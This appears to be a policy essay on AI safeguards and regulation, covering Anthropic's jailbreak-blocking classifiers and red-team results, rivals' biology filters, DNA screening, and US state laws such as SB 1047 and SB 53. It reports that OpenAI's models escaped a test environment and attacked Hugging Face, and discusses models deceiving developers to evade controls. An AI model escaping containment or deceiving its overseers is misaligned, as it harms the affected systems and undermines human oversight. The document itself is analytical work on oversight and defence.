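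Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that another AI model had written. It began with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules on what kinds of help are allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals but forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model write both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, then reworded and translated them for variety. Without the harmless examples, the classifiers would block many legitimate questions. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples.

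The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that novices cannot check what a model tells them, so they would need a method that works reliably and at every step. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that making a biological weapon takes a long time and would require repeated help from the model. The filters therefore do not have to stop someone from learning a single, easily found fact.

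### What the protection costs

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break its first prototype, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

The researchers then built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

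These figures, from January 2025, are for a version the researchers trained on rules about chemical weapons, though they are often quoted as if they measured protection against biological weapons. They also come from automated tests, and people proved more resourceful. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on a public demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than real misuse because a grading program told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be weapon maker could learn only by trying it, and because Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week of the test.

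A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a successor that needs far less computation. It takes some of the model's internal calculations as it writes an answer and feeds them into a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no computation. The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to a closer check, and the user may never notice it.

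The researchers developed this design in stages. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
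| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one twenty-ninth as much computing as the first generation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%, which is consistent with the table. The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, is also correct, but it compares the final system with the one in the table that uses the most computing, which was an intermediate version.

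In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the first-generation system and the final one, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.073% figure when they measured the first generation again. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

It is also uncertain how much stronger the new system is. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but testers repeat approaches that look promising. The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. Anthropic employees wrote both papers, but much of the attacking was done by outside testers, who could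 earn money by succeeding.

An average over all traffic also understates how much refusals affect biologists, because most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, whereas some biologists do so every day. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, tested how three Claude models assessed dangerous and benign biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign ones, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. Such refusals leave a scientist without an answer whether they come from a separate filter or from the model's own training.

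Haiku 4.5 disrupted legitimate users the least, but it refused none of the toxin sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of them. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8%, but it disrupted harmless work nearly six times as much as Opus did. A developer can reduce this trade-off by loosening its filters for people it trusts. Anthropic exempts some customers from parts of the filtering after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed its rules in the past.

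### How fast other developers followed

Anthropic activated its stricter protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company wanted to practise using them before they became necessary, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model to be less dangerous than feared. At first the filters covered only biological weapons.

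OpenAI announced its plans a month later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). One of its executives said that detection would need "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. For the first time, it applied the safeguards that its framework reserves for models with "High" capability in biology, meaning those that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any single one looking alarming. It soon made the same decision about the reasoning version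 of its next main model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

The other large American developers introduced safeguards at about the same time. In August 2025, Google DeepMind took precautions with its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model because it might have reached an early warning level for help with such weapons. That month, xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in its documentation for Grok 4.

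Developers have since arrived at similar designs. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation is about biology and, if it is, runs a slower model that reasons about the danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on cheap probes backed by a language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper that compares such systems, Google's combination sends about 8% of traffic to the language model, performs better than that model alone, and costs about a fiftieth as much to run. OpenAI's later list of its biology safeguards, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, also includes expert testing, enforcement against users who break the rules, and tighter security for its more dangerous models.

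Safeguards with similar designs can differ in strength. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safeguards, reports that the model's training prevented bad answers to 88% of the requests in one test set and 97% in another, while a separate monitor caught 84% in a third. If the two layers failed independently at the worse of these rates, about 2% of dangerous requests would get through both. The failures are probably not independent, though, because a request that gets past one layer may well get past the other. AI Lab Watch called the defences moderately robust and expected sophisticated users to do better than the testers. The figures can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because each company wrote its own tests.

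Four leading developers had adopted some form of these protections within about three months, whereas safety frameworks took 17 months to reach a similar group. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that company measures can spread quickly. It is weaker evidence that the others copied Anthropic, because their models were approaching the same level of ability at the same time, and under the frameworks they had already published, they were supposed to act when that happened. The others put their protections in place about half a year before Anthropic reported its much cheaper system in January 2026, so they did not wait for the cost to fall.

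### A model of safety against usefulness

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, often thinks about such measures as a trade between safety and usefulness. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he supposes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, whether in money, speed or quality, to make its AI safer. Someone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that add more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to raise that limit, known as its safety budget. A developer with a large enough budget might even choose not to release a model.

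Suppose a developer will accept 5% more computing to keep its model from helping with weapons. Screening all its traffic with the first-generation classifiers would add 23.7%, so it could screen only about a fifth. If misuse were spread evenly, this would stop about 20% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The successor can screen all the traffic for about 1% more computing, leaving 4% for other safeguards. Without the successor, screening everything would require persuading the developer to accept nearly five times as much extra computing as it wanted to.

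Anthropic's researchers first accepted a 50% increase in computing for a classifier that read both sides of the conversation, which roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses. They then cut the computing required by more than 97% while keeping that gain. However, a company that makes its safeguards more efficient may keep the same level of protection and use the computing it saves for its product rather than for more safety.

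Shlegeris thinks this model fits two kinds of developer. The first shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is close behind. The second doesn't share those concerns but will make limited concessions, for example to keep valuable employees from leaving. In both cases, people who understand the danger choose the measures, so they tend to pick the most effective ones for the money.

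It fits badly when pressure comes from people with other beliefs. A company that wants to calm its critics will choose the least expensive measure that calms them, which may do little for safety. Shlegeris sees the same problem with regulation. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance that outsiders can verify, and companies lobby to change the text. A law that required Anthropic's original pair of classifiers by name in early 2025 would have locked in a system weaker than the one Anthropic described a year later and about 29 times as expensive.

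A law could avoid this by setting a limit on risk and leaving the method to the company. Shlegeris doubts that such a law would work for AI takeover, the danger he cares about most. He expects companies to run a risk so high that a government that believed the estimate would do something far more drastic than set a limit, so he would distrust a company's report that it was below the limit. This objection is weaker for biological filters, because outside testers can attack a filter and report how often they succeed. A regulator could require a certain result in those tests without anyone having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

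### Ten concerned employees

Shlegeris's earlier essay *Ten people on the inside* considers how much could be done with almost no budget. It imagines a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own systems might act against it. Only ten employees really worry about this. They can start projects but have little influence, and the company keeps them on because leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

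Those ten could install only safeguards that used few resources and placed almost no burden on other staff. Shlegeris pictured the group having about 3% of the company's computing power, and the company would remove any safeguard that made someone's work harder. The safeguards could be as complicated as the group liked, provided that it handled the complications itself. Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, and that researchers outside the company should develop techniques that such a group could use.

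Readers with experience of large companies found this too hopeful. One, drawing partly on his time at Google, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. Commercial AI systems are complicated and operate under many constraints, so even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another agreed that nobody wants to touch a system that only just works. The first reader allowed one exception: reviewing records of how the company's own staff used its AI, after the fact and without interrupting them. He also thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic than 3%.

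The biological filters give some support to both sides. The first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, so it would have fitted into 3% of a company's total computing only if answering users took up less than about an eighth of that total. The successor would fit into the same 3% even if answering users took up all of the company's computing. Better research can therefore make a safeguard affordable for a group with very little money.

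But by Karnofsky's account, the filters needed cooperation from several departments as well as computing power, and Anthropic's public policy helped to secure that cooperation. Ten employees whom the company merely tolerated probably could not have obtained it. Anthropic also developed the version that needs less computing power after committing to one that needed more, so the later version might never have existed if the company had insisted on low computing use from the start.

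Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people installing techniques that place little burden on companies will account for an important part of the reduction in risk. But he is now less enthusiastic about that approach and more interested in pressing companies to accept larger burdens. He worries that looking at everything from a company's point of view led him to think too much about making the best of weak influence and too little about how to bring about major changes. He has not yet set out the full case for this shift, which moves him some way from Karnofsky, whose argument for company work rests on measures that burden companies little.

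### From blocked requests to risk

A filter that stops 95% of attempts could reduce the danger by more than 95%, because someone who cannot get reliable help may give up. It could also reduce the danger by much less, if the people who get past it are the most capable ones, or if the people it blocks would have failed in the laboratory even with the model's help.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic. The median expert thought it would be several times higher once AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. If developers safeguarded their models and governments required screening of DNA orders, the median expert thought the risk would fall most of the way back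 to its original level.

That is encouraging for safeguards, but it is informed opinion about an event with almost no precedents. Most of the experts also expected AI to take several more years to reach the level in question, while tests at about the same time suggested that one model already had. The lower estimate assumes both a company measure and a law, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

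Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. Models have long done alarmingly well on written tests. In 2025, every model that OpenAI tested on a set of virology questions, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the human average. But the seven specialists who examined ChatGPT Agent for the company thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgement. They also found errors that could waste months of a partly trained person's work and thousands of dollars.

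Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory study published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted a series of tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group. The study found no significant benefit from using AI.

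The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. So few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training, whom OpenAI's specialists expected the technology to help most. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

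If the result is right, the filters that developers introduced in the summer of 2025 probably prevented little harm by novices that summer, because the models could not yet help novices much. That would not make the filters a mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI both described them as precautions, and a company that waited for proof might build its first filter only after the danger had arrived. Of the terms in the formula for comparing measures, the filters' cost and how well they block requests are now fairly well known, but the baseline risk is still mostly a guess.

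### Models that anyone can download

All these filters run on the developer's own computers. When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, it no longer controls whether a filter runs. This is another case of the problem of the least protected model, and no agreement among closed developers can solve it.

Its size depends largely on how far open models trail the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the gap at about a year. Both are estimates of general ability, and a model could be further behind in biology than in programming or mathematics. The gap also changes with each major release.

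If open models trail closed ones by three months, a perfect filter on every closed model would delay misusers' access to any given ability by about three months. The filter would keep protecting the newest abilities as closed developers advance, but older ones would steadily become available without protection. The delay may still be worthwhile if governments and scientists use it to prepare, but the benefit is much smaller than one would expect from the 95% figure.

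Developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, warns that later changes to a model may partly restore what its developer left out. Developers can also estimate before release how dangerous an altered version would be, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models. OpenAI concluded that even a version deliberately trained for harm would stay below its "High" threshold. Such a test is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails it, and the companies most likely to do so are probably not the most worrying ones.

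### Screening orders for DNA

A law can require checks at a later stage that apply whichever AI model someone used, even one without safeguards. One such check is DNA synthesis screening. Many biological projects need custom DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. The seller compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and confirms that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

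Gene synthesis screening also began as a voluntary company measure. In 2009, several leading sellers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. The group has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity. That is high coverage compared with most pledges, but a person with bad intentions has reason to look for a seller in the other 20%. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so sellers that screen carefully risk losing business to those that don't.

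A country that made screening mandatory would address both problems within its borders, and sellers who already screen would have a reason to support the rule because it would bind their competitors. But progress has been slow. In 2024 the US government published a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. It did not bind sellers or cover customers who used private money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

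The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for making the screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal funding, this time with enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed its own screening duties as part of a wider biotechnology law. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for DNA sellers. Both measures were still proposals in early 2026, about 17 years after the sellers' own screening agreement. The leading AI developers, by comparison, had put their filters in place in a single summer.

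The measure that can be adopted faster is not necessarily the better use of effort, because the two address different weaknesses. Filters guard the most capable models against misuse from the day of release, but they lose much of their value as open models catch up. A DNA screening law would be useful however capable open models become, and it could also stop people who never used AI. It would need competent inspectors and similar rules abroad, since customers can order DNA from other countries.

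## State laws on frontier AI in the United States

Three American states have passed laws that apply directly to frontier AI developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. The laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In 2024, California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Comparing that bill with the later laws shows roughly what advocates gave up to get laws passed.

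### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model or using it for its own work.

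An independent auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

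SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases went furthest beyond company practice, because a court could have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Company safety frameworks leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Supporters, opponents and amendments

The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in many AI companies, opposed it, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk backed the bill, though he called it a "tough call", and that several leading Democrats opposed it, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and London Breed,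 then mayor of San Francisco. Newsom is also a Democrat, so their opposition probably made a veto easier for him.

Wiener made large concessions. An early version of the bill, with changes marked by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have set up an agency called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify some of their claims under penalty of perjury. By August 2024, the bill no longer included either provision.

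Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which backed the bill, listed the other changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. The state could seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. People who spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model had no duties under the bill.

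A few amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some parts blacked out, and the state had to write binding rules for auditors.

The concessions won over Anthropic. In July, the company had written to a member of the state Assembly that it could support the bill if Wiener amended it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). After he did, Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs". Meta was harder to persuade, and its representative had already called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

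### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wanted rules based on more evidence.

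Newsom probably rejected the first bill and signed another a year later mainly because the second required much less of developers. His objection about size was reasonable, since training methods improve and a given ability needs less computing power each year. But the law he signed has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses even more on large developers than the bill he rejected. He signed it even though trade groups pointed this out and quoted his own experts in support.

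### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation of models. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, that January. He used it to carry out some of the group's recommendations.

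SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must report confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers that exceed the computing threshold have lighter duties.

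Wiener cut back even this bill as it moved through the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the final version. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. He lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He also limited some types of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, and removed protection for contractors who report dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

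More than 50 organisations, from AI safety groups to trade unions, registered support for the bill, while nine opposed it or wanted further changes. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the supporters. The nine included the main trade associations for technology companies and the state's chamber of commerce, so the opposition was stronger than the count suggests. The Senate approved the bill 29 to 8 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

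SB 53 was signed about 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Safety frameworks had taken about 17 months to spread from Anthropic to the other leading American developers. A modest state law therefore did not take much longer to win than a modest company measure, although it required one failed bill, an expert commission and many concessions.

### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) |
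|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same number of operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Detailed plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Published framework, with its limits and safeguards chosen by the developer |
| Dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
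| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
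| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Computing clusters | Must identify large customers | No requirement |

Nearly every provision that could have forced a developer to change or withhold a model disappeared. The remaining duties mostly require developers to document their practices, disclose them to the public or the state, and follow them. A $1 million penalty is also small for these companies, since even a developer just above the revenue threshold would lose only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

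SB 53 is stronger than the vetoed SB 1047 in one way. The state can seek a penalty as soon as a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or does not report an incident. SB 1047 would have allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, although a court could have ordered a developer to comply earlier.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and incident reports, but developers had only 72 hours to report an incident and faced fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

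Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version removed the ban, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. It also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. For a developer that already complies with SB 53, it mainly adds faster reporting and a regulator with staff assigned to the subject.

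Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Wiener's SB 53 had included the same requirement, starting in 2030, but he could not keep it in the bill.

Audits add more to company practice than any other requirement in the three enacted laws, because developers have usually judged their own compliance. But outside certification did not significantly reduce accidents at chemical plants, so Illinois's audits may achieve little unless someone makes companies fix the problems auditors find.

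### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is still no good measurement of its effect on safety. The first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will combine the reports without naming companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, stresses that the choices California still has to make in implementing the law will influence AI governance elsewhere.

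In February 2026, in one of the first public accusations under the law, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows the weakness of letting companies write the standard that the state enforces. Developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because these are harder to break than precise ones.

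Another limit of SB 53 is that a developer may rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic was thus able to drop its pledge to pause that month, less than two months after the law took effect. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic had warned that without the law, competition might push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The company went on to disclose more but weakened a promise about its conduct, and the law protects only the disclosure.

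The biggest legal action so far seems to rest on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

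California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. That law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had found. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

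SB 53's definitions may help to explain why older laws were useful. A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

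The attack on Hugging Face did no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, so only the last of these seems likely to fit. Even that excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue about whether this was such a test. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, because it counted a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. A reporting system is most useful for near misses like this one, because others still have a chance to prevent something worse.

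Bonta also cited OpenAI's public assurances in the case. The company had said that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but he alleged that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. A voluntary promise can therefore expose a company to a lawsuit if the company does not keep it. That risk alone might lead developers to promise less, but SB 53 limits their ability to do so by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

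### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws on AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding and looked for a compromise, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

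President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. But it can make other states hesitate to pass similar laws, since they would risk a lawsuit and the loss of federal money. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eight days after the order, and Illinois still passed its own law.

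Bonta has said he opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI. The leaked draft that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 shows that blocking state rules also appeals to a company that supports regulation. Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a strong federal law could cover more developers than any state's. The danger is that Congress removes the state laws and puts little in their place. SB 53 offers a milder solution by letting California accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict.

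The 99 to 1 vote shows that the technology industry does not always get what it wants from Congress. Some senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on copying musicians' voices, and others objected to the federal government telling states what to do, so the vote does not mean that 99 senators wanted to regulate frontier AI. Stopping a bill in Congress is usually easier than passing one. That protected the states' laws in this case, but it has also kept advocates from getting a federal law.

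### The money and the people

Companies and investors have spent heavily to influence who writes the next laws. Their main tool is the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The sums below were public by February 2026.

| Group | Main backers | Sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | Against strict state rules, for a single national framework |
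| Meta's political committees | Meta | $65 million set aside for state elections | For candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | For AI safeguards and against blocking state laws |

On these figures, opponents of strict state rules had about nine and a half times as much money as Anthropic gave the other side. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap because Public First Action also had other donors. Even so, the opponents' $190 million is about 15 times what supporters spent on Proposition 12, California's strongest cage-free law. Leading the Future named as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too.

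These laws also have few advocates. In 2025, the head of a small American advocacy group estimated from public staff lists that the United States had the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates and 203 full-time researchers working on AI governance. Leading the Future's funding for 2025 amounts to more than $2 million for each of those advocates.

His count is rough, because he sorted people by job title and did not publish the list. He left out his own ten staff and anyone whose work was mainly technical. He also had an interest in the result, because he was arguing that donors should move money from research to advocacy, and most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group. Even if his total is off by a factor of two, it is still tiny compared with the industry on the other side.

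The small number of people working on AI policy may be one reason laws have been hard to win, in which case each extra advocate could achieve a lot. However, three states passed laws with very few people working on them full time. Karnofsky found policy unpromising in July 2025, when he was thinking mostly of federal policy, and California enacted SB 53 two months later.

### Laws built from company practice

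SB 53 is an example of codification, the process Karnofsky had hoped for, in which legislators turn existing company practice into a legal duty. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. The White House study of 16 companies by Wang, Huang and colleagues provides some of the evidence for comparing the duties below with what companies did before the law.

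| Duty in SB 53 | Company practice before the law |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework with danger thresholds and safeguards | Every leading American developer did this by early 2025 |
| Publish test results with each new model | Common, but the detail varied greatly |
| Describe how the company protects model weights | 11 of 16 companies scored zero on this White House commitment |
| Follow the published framework | Companies promised to, but no public body enforced it |
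| Report serious incidents and internal risks to the state | 2 of 16 had shown that they shared non-public information with the government |

SB 53's requirements to publish a framework and reports on new models therefore codified existing practice, while reporting to the state was new for most companies. As the first two rows show, the law did not widen coverage much, because most developers big enough to fall under it had already published frameworks. Trade groups had their own reasons for attacking the bill, but they were right to complain that its revenue threshold left out companies like DeepSeek, which had shown that a small firm can build a powerful model. This gap matters for any harm that depends on the least protected model.

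SB 1047 would have tied the law more closely to company practice than SB 53 does. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of developers with similarly powerful models. If one company had invented a better safeguard and others had adopted it, a company without it would have been easier to sue. Anthropic's cheaper biological filters, for example, might have become part of the standard without new legislation. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it takes account of industry best practice.

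Some critics of safety frameworks think codifying them is a poor way to make law. They argue that companies publish rules they can accept, so a legislature that starts from those rules has let the industry write the first draft. The record partly supports them. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, release ban and audits went beyond what companies normally did, and SB 53 left out all three. New York also dropped its release ban. Illinois's audits are the main exception so far.

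### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Company action can also hinder a law by making it seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how this could happen. In the model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend the time and money needed to organise and press for a law. If it does, a political contest determines how strict the law will be.

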